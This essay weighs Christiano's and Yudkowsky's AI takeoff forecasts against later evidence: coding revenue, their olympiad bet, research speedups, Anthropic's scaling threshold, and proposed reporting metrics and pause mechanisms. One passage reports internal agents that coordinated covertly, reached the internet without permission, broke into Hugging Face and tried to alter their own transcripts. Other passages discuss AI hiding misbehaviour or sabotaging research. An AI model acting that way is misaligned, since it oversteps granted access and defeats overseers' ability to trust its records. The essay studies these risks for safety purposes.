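Christiano's expectations for revenue from AI coding tools were too cautious. If Codex had earned $10 million in 2022 and doubled every year, it would have earned $160 million in 2026. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* calls coding agents an enormous moneymaker and the tool behind the acceleration of AI research. Christiano and Yudkowsky considered betting on whether Codex's revenue would follow a smooth exponential or a jumpier path, but never agreed on terms. Yudkowsky worried that competition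 would hold down revenue even if the tools became much more valuable, while Christiano worried that slow adoption would make revenue grow smoothly even if ability jumped. Both are good reasons not to use revenue figures to settle the dispute now.

Christiano gave the hundreds of billions of dollars at Google as his example of things getting "crazy", so that forecast isn't overdue. Spending also still seems far below that level. If a company had 5,000 researchers using an average of $2,000 of agent computation a day, roughly three times the median at OpenAI in August 2026, it would spend about $3.7 billion a year. The staff number and the average are guesses, and the total leaves out the chips that run experiments, but it is a small fraction of what Christiano described.

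Christiano was wrong about Nvidia. He thought that Google was catching up quickly and that competition would erode Nvidia's prices, which he put at ten times cost. A similar bet had already cost him some gains the previous year, when his other semiconductor shares rose 50% and Nvidia rose 70%. In 2025, Nvidia became the first company worth $4 trillion. This counts a little against his broader expectation that large leads don't last in fields worth a lot of money. Yudkowsky gets no credit here because he made no forecast about Nvidia.

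### What Yudkowsky allowed and what he predicted

Most of Yudkowsky's remarks were about which outcomes were compatible with his view. He said he would have no right to be very surprised if Codex stagnated for five years, or if it took a massive leap in two and programmers everywhere adopted it. Almost any history of coding tools would fit a range that wide. He also said that if AI was a big deal in ten years without being generally intelligent, we might see a "super Codex" by then. He hadn't predicted useful coding tools, but they don't contradict his view.

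Yudkowsky explained in the comments below the chat why he and Christiano found it so hard to bet. He described his own story as business as usual until the world starts to end sharply, and Christiano's as smooth growth that ends the world smoothly, so both would forecast the next few years by extending straight lines. Christiano replied that if they agreed about the near future, Yudkowsky shouldn't say in five years that the world had turned out as he said. By the same reasoning, Christiano can take only limited credit for trends that both of them would have extended.

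Yudkowsky also described a powerful prototype as a possibility rather than a prediction, and there are now fewer ways it could happen. The leading companies' main systems are good enough to help with AI research, and the companies use them for it, so neither of his reasons why earlier systems might go unused applies to these systems. A prototype could still come from a neglected line of research, or a new design could be so much better that the help from earlier systems hardly matters.

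Yudkowsky came closest to a testable prediction when Christiano asked about AI doing all AI research. He said this sounded like something that happens after the end of the world, "hence doesn't happen", though he didn't want to be definite before he understood what it meant. Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*, expects the whole process to be automated. *The Gentle Singularity; the Fast Takeoff* describes OpenAI's goals as a research "intern" by September 2026 and a fully automated researcher by March 2028. OpenAI's chief scientist called GPT-6 Astra such an intern that September. If AI does all the research at some company for six months and people are still alive, Yudkowsky's remark will have been wrong.

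Christiano proposed betting Yudkowsky that world output would grow by 10% in some year before any catastrophe. Yudkowsky would win only if the catastrophe came first, and then nobody would be left to give him the credit. Christiano acknowledged this problem: "but you don't get to win until doom". It makes a record of won and lost bets a somewhat unfair way to compare the two men, but it also means that Yudkowsky can't count the absence of a catastrophe as a point in his favour.

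### The olympiad bet

The one formal bet between Christiano and Yudkowsky came from a disagreement in November 2021 about whether an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. Christiano first put the chance at 4%, then raised it to 8% after looking at past problems and medal thresholds. Yudkowsky said at least 16%. Christiano recorded these odds in 2022 in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, where he also gave an AI less than a 4% chance of solving the hardest problem.

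In July 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 points out of 42, exactly the gold threshold. According to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025), both solved the first five problems and failed the sixth, the hardest. Yudkowsky therefore won the bet on gold, and Christiano confirmed the result.

Yudkowsky had given the outcome twice the probability Christiano had, so someone who trusted them equally beforehand should now trust Yudkowsky twice as much on this kind of question. Christiano had said losing might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%. But he had also said he would change his mind less if an AI won gold in only some of the years from 2022 to 2025 without solving the hardest problems, and that is what happened.

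The result was surprising more for its timing than for the size of the improvement. Google's system had scored 28 points in 2024, with more time, and the 2025 score was one problem higher. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* adds that the five problems solved in 2025 were all significantly easier than the hardest one Google's system had solved the year before. The method changed more, from a specialised system in 2024 to what OpenAI described as a general language model working without tools in 2025.

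Christiano badly underestimated the pace. In 2021 his median guess was that in five years, automated solvers could do 10% of the problems on the olympiad's shortlist, excluding two kinds that are easier for machines. He also pointed out that few people had worked on proving theorems by machine, so a surprise there would be weak evidence about progress in crowded fields. The bet is a weak test of how jumpy AI progress is, and it doesn't test whether AI speeds up AI research.

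### Why early acceleration can't refute the threshold

Yudkowsky's threshold is at a level of ability that AI hasn't reached, so measurements below that level can't rule out something unusual happening there. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* gives an example in which an AI's effective IQ triples every year, but the early effects give little idea of the later ones. Someone publishes a paper in a minor journal in the year it rises from 5 to 15, and society changes completely in the year it rises from 66 to 200.

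Early acceleration should still make an abrupt takeoff seem less likely, because some of Yudkowsky's routes to one involve weaker AI being useless or unused. An abrupt takeoff caused by a threshold in the self-improvement feedback doesn't require either. The next table uses invented probabilities to show how the evidence affects each possibility.

| Possibility | Probability before | Chance of a large early speedup | Probability after seeing one |
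|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual takeoff | 50% | 80% | 70% |
| Abrupt, with weaker AI useless or unused | 25% | 10% | 4% |
| Abrupt, with weaker AI useful but a threshold ahead | 25% | 60% | 26% |

The total probability of an abrupt takeoff falls from 50% to 30%, but the probability of a threshold barely changes. It would rise to 32% if a threshold were as compatible with early speedups as a gradual takeoff is. People who expected an abrupt takeoff mainly because they thought weaker AI would be useless should therefore have changed their minds a good deal by now, but those who expected it because of a threshold have much less reason to.

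Yudkowsky has accepted slight evidence of this kind before. Christiano and Yudkowsky record that in October 2021 he posted a graph that struck him as "an iota of evidence for Paul over Eliezer". But his argument that AI is dangerous no longer needs an abrupt takeoff, if it ever did. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI will at some point become able to overpower humanity, and that safety methods developed before then will have to work on the first real attempt. There would still be such a point if progress were gradual. The AI in the book's fictional scenario spends a long time spreading and gathering resources before it becomes superintelligent. A steady speedup in research would thus be evidence against Yudkowsky's 2021 account of takeoff but would do little to weaken the book's main argument.

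Christiano's statements in 2026, when he joined the OpenAI board and when he spoke to Patel, were mostly about how soon a very rapid acceleration could come. Present speedups haven't settled the older dispute, and his statements don't depend on their having done so. People running AI companies are also unsure what these speedups imply. In a joint statement that Clark reproduces, signatories including the chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence wrote that leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that it is hard to predict how much this will accelerate progress.

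### Observations that would separate the two views

A steady climb through higher speedups would be much better evidence for Christiano than a speedup of nearly two. As one example of a steady climb, suppose AI gave no help in February 2025 and one divided by the research speedup has fallen in a straight line since then. The builders of the first nuclear pile used this method, but neither Christiano nor Yudkowsky has endorsed it for AI. METR's evidence from Anthropic fits speedups from about 1.2 to 2.1 in October 2026, so the table covers that range.

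| Speedup in October 2026 | Months until 2 times | Months until 3 times | Months until 5 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 40 | 60 | 76 |
| 1.7 | 4 | 12 | 19 |
| 2.1 | Already passed | 5 | 11 |

The dates are far too uncertain to use as a forecast. But even in the bottom row, research takes about five months to speed up from three to five times its original pace. A rise from two to five times that pace within a few weeks would not fit any row.

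Several observations would favour Christiano:

- The overall speedup passes two, three and five times with months in between, at more than one company, and many separate improvements contribute to it.
- Each important new method has a weaker version that already helped, or gives part of the benefit when a company uses it on a smaller scale.
- AI does all the research at some company for months, and progress speeds up no more sharply than it did just before.
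- World output grows by 10% in a year because of AI. Yudkowsky agreed that this would sound much more like Christiano's forecast, though its absence would tell us little about research inside AI companies.

Other observations would favour Yudkowsky:

- The speedup stays near two for a year or more while models keep improving on tests, then multiplies within weeks of one new method.
- Weaker versions of that method do almost nothing, and removing it returns research to its old pace.
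- A project with little funding overtakes the leading companies by using an approach they had neglected.
- Trends from smaller models stop predicting what larger ones can do, at about the size where AI becomes good at research in general. Christiano asked in 2021 whether Yudkowsky expected the curves to look distinctive there, and Yudkowsky didn't commit himself.

A single bottleneck, such as human approval of experiments, could also cause a stall and then a jump when it is removed, which would be harder to interpret. A company could test this by removing the same bottleneck for an older model. If the older model also speeds up research enormously, people had been holding back ability that already existed, which is Christiano's exception. If only the newest model does, a threshold in ability is more likely.

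Reliability is a good place to look for such a jump. Redwood Research expected that by the end of 2026, AI would succeed half the time on software tasks that take a person years or decades, but 90% of the time only on tasks that take hours or days. Closing that gap task by task would look like the gradual automation Christiano describes, but a single training method that closed most of it at once could turn an assistant that needs constant checking into a researcher that works alone.

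The speedup might also level off without any jump. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* argues that self-improvement is real but won't lead to a fast takeoff. If research stayed at about twice its old pace for many years while companies kept adding chips and better models, Christiano would have been right that weaker AI speeds up research first, but both he and Yudkowsky would have been wrong about what came next.

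## Whether earlier acceleration gives warning and time for safety work

If weaker AI speeds up research well before a takeoff, people have time to prepare. They can use the same systems for alignment research, which tries to make AI do what its developers intend, and governments can see the danger in advance. If the takeoff is the first clear sign, neither is possible. Christiano expects early acceleration to help a good deal with the research, but he is much more pessimistic about the politics. Yudkowsky expects it to help little with either.

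### Putting precursors to work on alignment

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (June 2022), Christiano expected AI to start helping with alignment in small ways, by suggesting ideas, spotting problems in them and proposing changes, well before it could double the pace of AI research. By the time it could double that pace, he thought, it could also greatly speed up alignment research. A fast-approaching takeoff would then be less frightening than it sounds, because the AI hastening it would also bring solutions closer. Christiano granted that this doesn't make the problem go away, since it isn't obvious that AI will solve alignment if people can't.

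Christiano also thought Yudkowsky was treating two separate claims as one. He agreed that developers must get alignment right on the first try that really matters, but not that they can learn nothing from failures before then. Researchers can already build small models that go wrong in instructive ways. They can even study how an AI might behave well only to fool its trainers.

Yudkowsky doubts that such lessons carry over. He thinks nobody can solve alignment by adjusting systems too weak to be dangerous and hoping that their good behaviour survives in stronger ones. He would rather halt AI development and find ways to make people more intelligent before resuming it. If he is right, faster research on weak systems will mostly produce knowledge that doesn't apply to stronger ones.

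In 2026, Claude agents beat two researchers on an alignment problem, which is some evidence for Christiano's view. The computation cost about $18,000, so a company could afford much more of this work. But the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models, which is the kind of failure Yudkowsky worries about.

How much earlier acceleration helps safety depends largely on whether people can check AI's alignment work. Christiano thinks checking work is far easier than producing it in virtually every field. Checking may be harder in alignment, though. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) says that safety is harder to measure than capability, especially if AI systems hide their misbehaviour. For example, it is easier to time a program than to measure whether a model would turn on its developers once it could get away with it. AI could therefore double the pace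 of capabilities research while speeding up alignment research much less.

According to a comment under *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky*, plans to hand alignment to AI need a system that can do research alone but isn't yet much more capable than people. Developers may find it hard to stop at that level, even if progress up to that point was gradual.

### Danger that arrives before self-improvement

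The pace of AI research could also be the wrong thing to watch. In June 2022, Soares and Bensinger, in *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?*, answered critics who thought MIRI had dwelt on the idea too much. Their explanation was that around 2008 many people denied that AI could ever far exceed humans, and self-improvement was a cautious argument that it could. (One reader objected that MIRI's predecessor, the Singularity Institute, had actually planned to build a self-improving AI.)

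They wrote that they had since learned that people might stumble into AI that does "crazy stuff before it does much self-improvement". The first general AI might be too messy to redesign itself, yet able to invent molecular machines that kill everyone. In that case, tracking the speed of AI research would give no warning.

In a reply to the post, Christiano argued that if AI improves AI by doing ordinary research, aligning future systems should be a lot like aligning present ones. He found it strange to dismiss work on aligning present systems if there was even a 50% chance that ordinary training would drive the crucial improvements. Soares answered that he expected sudden shocks like the one that separated humans from chimpanzees, whatever the mechanism, so his pessimism didn't depend on self-improvement.

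Christiano thinks that before any AI can build molecular machines, other systems will have either transformed research or killed people by more ordinary means. That is a reasonable reply, but it is a forecast about the order in which abilities arrive, and the speedups measured so far don't test it. Developers would therefore have to test for dangerous abilities directly as well as watch the pace of research.

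### Whether anyone acts

Yudkowsky and Christiano partly agree about how institutions would respond. Yudkowsky thinks precursors could exist and earn money without changing the outcome. Christiano's 2022 post concedes much of this. He expected no "fire alarm", a moment when everybody agrees that the danger is real, and thought the world might well respond uselessly even if everybody did agree. In 2019 he had given even odds that humanity would rise to such a challenge, and the pandemic lowered his confidence. He also pointed out that companies can probably build valuable products without solving alignment, so nothing will force them to solve it until it is too late.

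Failures have appeared early. Chan and colleagues report that OpenAI ran about 1,200 internal agents on separate hacking tests. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with their own transcripts. Christiano expected people to learn from correctable failures like this.

Acting on such lessons is harder when competitors don't. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to stop training a model that had crossed a danger threshold unless it could be sure of safety, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. An executive said unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". This counts in Yudkowsky's favour because the company had foreseen the danger and still loosened its promise as the danger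 came closer.

### Anthropic's threshold, and why it may trip late

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, contains a threshold for automated AI research. The company will consider it met in either of two cases:

- Its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers, at no more than five times the cost.
- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities as a whole to improve at double the previous rate, and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. The trend must also look likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

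Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that "doubling" meant twice the progress in capabilities. The earlier wording could also be read as twice the productivity of researchers, which is much easier to reach.

Anthropic's own example shows how much algorithmic research must speed up to double the overall rate of progress. Suppose training computation triples in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain. If computation still only triples, algorithms must improve 27-fold, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress. If AI only doubled the pace of algorithmic research, algorithms would improve ninefold and the combined gain would be 27-fold, which is one and a half times the normal rate of progress.

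Companies might also buy chips faster. If computation and algorithms each improve ninefold in a year, the combined improvement does reach 81-fold, but half of the acceleration comes from chips, and Anthropic has to judge whether automation's half is substantial enough. The same problem is larger in Kwa's case, where research inputs grow fivefold and AI accounts for only a doubling. People who have to cope with faster progress will hardly care what caused it.

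The threshold also depends on the baseline. Anthropic compares the current rate of progress with the fastest sustained rate it has seen without significant help from AI. If the baseline includes the period after April 2024, when scores on Epoch AI's index began rising 90% faster, the threshold is nearly four times the pace before that date.

The word "expects" lets Anthropic act before the doubling shows up in the data. Doing so takes judgement, and the evidence for such judgements has been limited. In February 2026 the company was assessing an older threshold, the ability to automate entry-level research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that most of the relevant tests had become too easy for Claude Opus 4.6, so the decision rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff.

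Crossing the threshold doesn't automatically stop development, either. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that crossing it commits Anthropic to pursue goals on its safety roadmap, including ambitious security research and keeping logs of all critical AI development so that AI can search them for problems. Anthropic also promises to delay development as needed if it has a model past the threshold and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, so the promise wouldn't apply in a close race.

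### What outsiders could see

Outsiders learn of an acceleration inside a company only if somebody reports it. Chan and colleagues find that existing mandatory rules either don't adequately cover the internal use of AI for AI research or don't specify which indicators to report. They suggest that governments consider requiring companies to send standard reports to the government and to outside auditors.

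Some of the reporting would help predict an intelligence explosion. For example, figures on how companies split research spending between staff, experiments and running AI workers would improve the uncertain estimates of returns to research effort. Other reports would help detect the start of an explosion by tracking the share of research contributions that AI produces and how quickly algorithms become more efficient. A third set would cover oversight, including how companies decide to use a system more widely and what has gone wrong. Governments could also place inspectors inside companies, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does at power plants.

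*Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes 14 metrics for this purpose. The table gives some of them.

| Indicator | What a change could mean |
|---|---|
| Share of computing power that goes to running AI internally | A rise suggests that AI is doing more of the research |
| Computing as a share of research spending | A rise suggests that machines are replacing staff |
| Number and seniority of researchers | A fall suggests automation, and leaves fewer people to oversee it |
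| Time researchers spend checking AI's work | A fall suggests weaker oversight |
| Defects in AI's work, sorted by how closely people checked it | A rise suggests that checking isn't keeping up |
| Attempts by AI to sabotage research or hide misbehaviour | A rise means that more oversight is needed |
| Progress on safety tasks compared with capability tasks | A widening gap means that safety is falling behind |

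None of these signs is reliable alone. For instance, a company might spend more on computing because chip prices rose. But a shift in how it uses its chips could show up within weeks, while a change in the trend of test scores takes several models to confirm.

Companies will want to keep some of these figures secret. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect the sensitive ones confidentially, perhaps as industry-wide totals. Outside researchers can already estimate staff numbers and computing power use from public sources.

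### How many months of warning

Suppose the pace of research doubles after 12 months, again after six more and again after three more, as in Christiano's schedule. A smooth curve through these points gives a pace of 24/(24 − *t*) times the original after *t* months, which reaches ten times the original after 21.6 months.

The last column of the table allows four months for the news to become public. This assumes that a company takes three months to be sure of what it is seeing and another 30 days to publish an analysis, which is the time Anthropic allows itself after determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks.

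| Pace that sets off the alarm | Month it happens | Months until the pace is tenfold | Months left once the public knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 8 | 13.6 | 9.6 |
| 2 times | 12 | 9.6 | 5.6 |
| 3 times | 16 | 5.6 | 1.6 |
| 5 times | 19.2 | 2.4 | None |

Three months would be quick, since METR had about a year of scores from Anthropic and its interval for the acceleration still ran from 1.5 to 2.8 times. Chan and colleagues calculate a slightly tighter schedule for the period after full automation, with about seven and a half months between a doubled pace and a tenfold one.

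Researchers can do more with these months than governments can. In the 9.6 months it takes AI research to go from twice its original pace to ten times, the field does about 39 months' worth of work at the original pace. If AI speeds up alignment research equally, alignment researchers also get 39 months' worth done, which is Christiano's point that both timetables move together. If alignment research never exceeds twice its original pace, they get 19 months' worth done. A legislature working at its usual speed has at most 9.6 months to act, or 5.6 if it has to wait for the company to publish.

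### Slowing down

Chan and colleagues therefore want governments to prepare before the evidence is available. Their suggestions include limits on how much capabilities may increase in a given period, safety conditions for continuing development, and ways to pause particular research jobs in data centres. They also warn that a government could abuse these powers by slowing every company except a favoured one.

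In June 2026, Anthropic argued that the world would benefit from being able to slow or pause the most advanced AI work so that society and alignment research could keep up. Anthropic could pause alone, but it thought this would mainly change who was in the lead. A useful pause would need several well-funded developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions, and each would have to verify that the others had stopped. Training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and a developer that secretly continued could take the lead.

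Anthropic notes that countries took decades to build verification systems for weapons treaties. On Christiano's schedule, even the earliest alarm in the table leaves less than ten months after the public hears of it. Governments and companies would therefore need a working way to check on one another before the alarm goes off.
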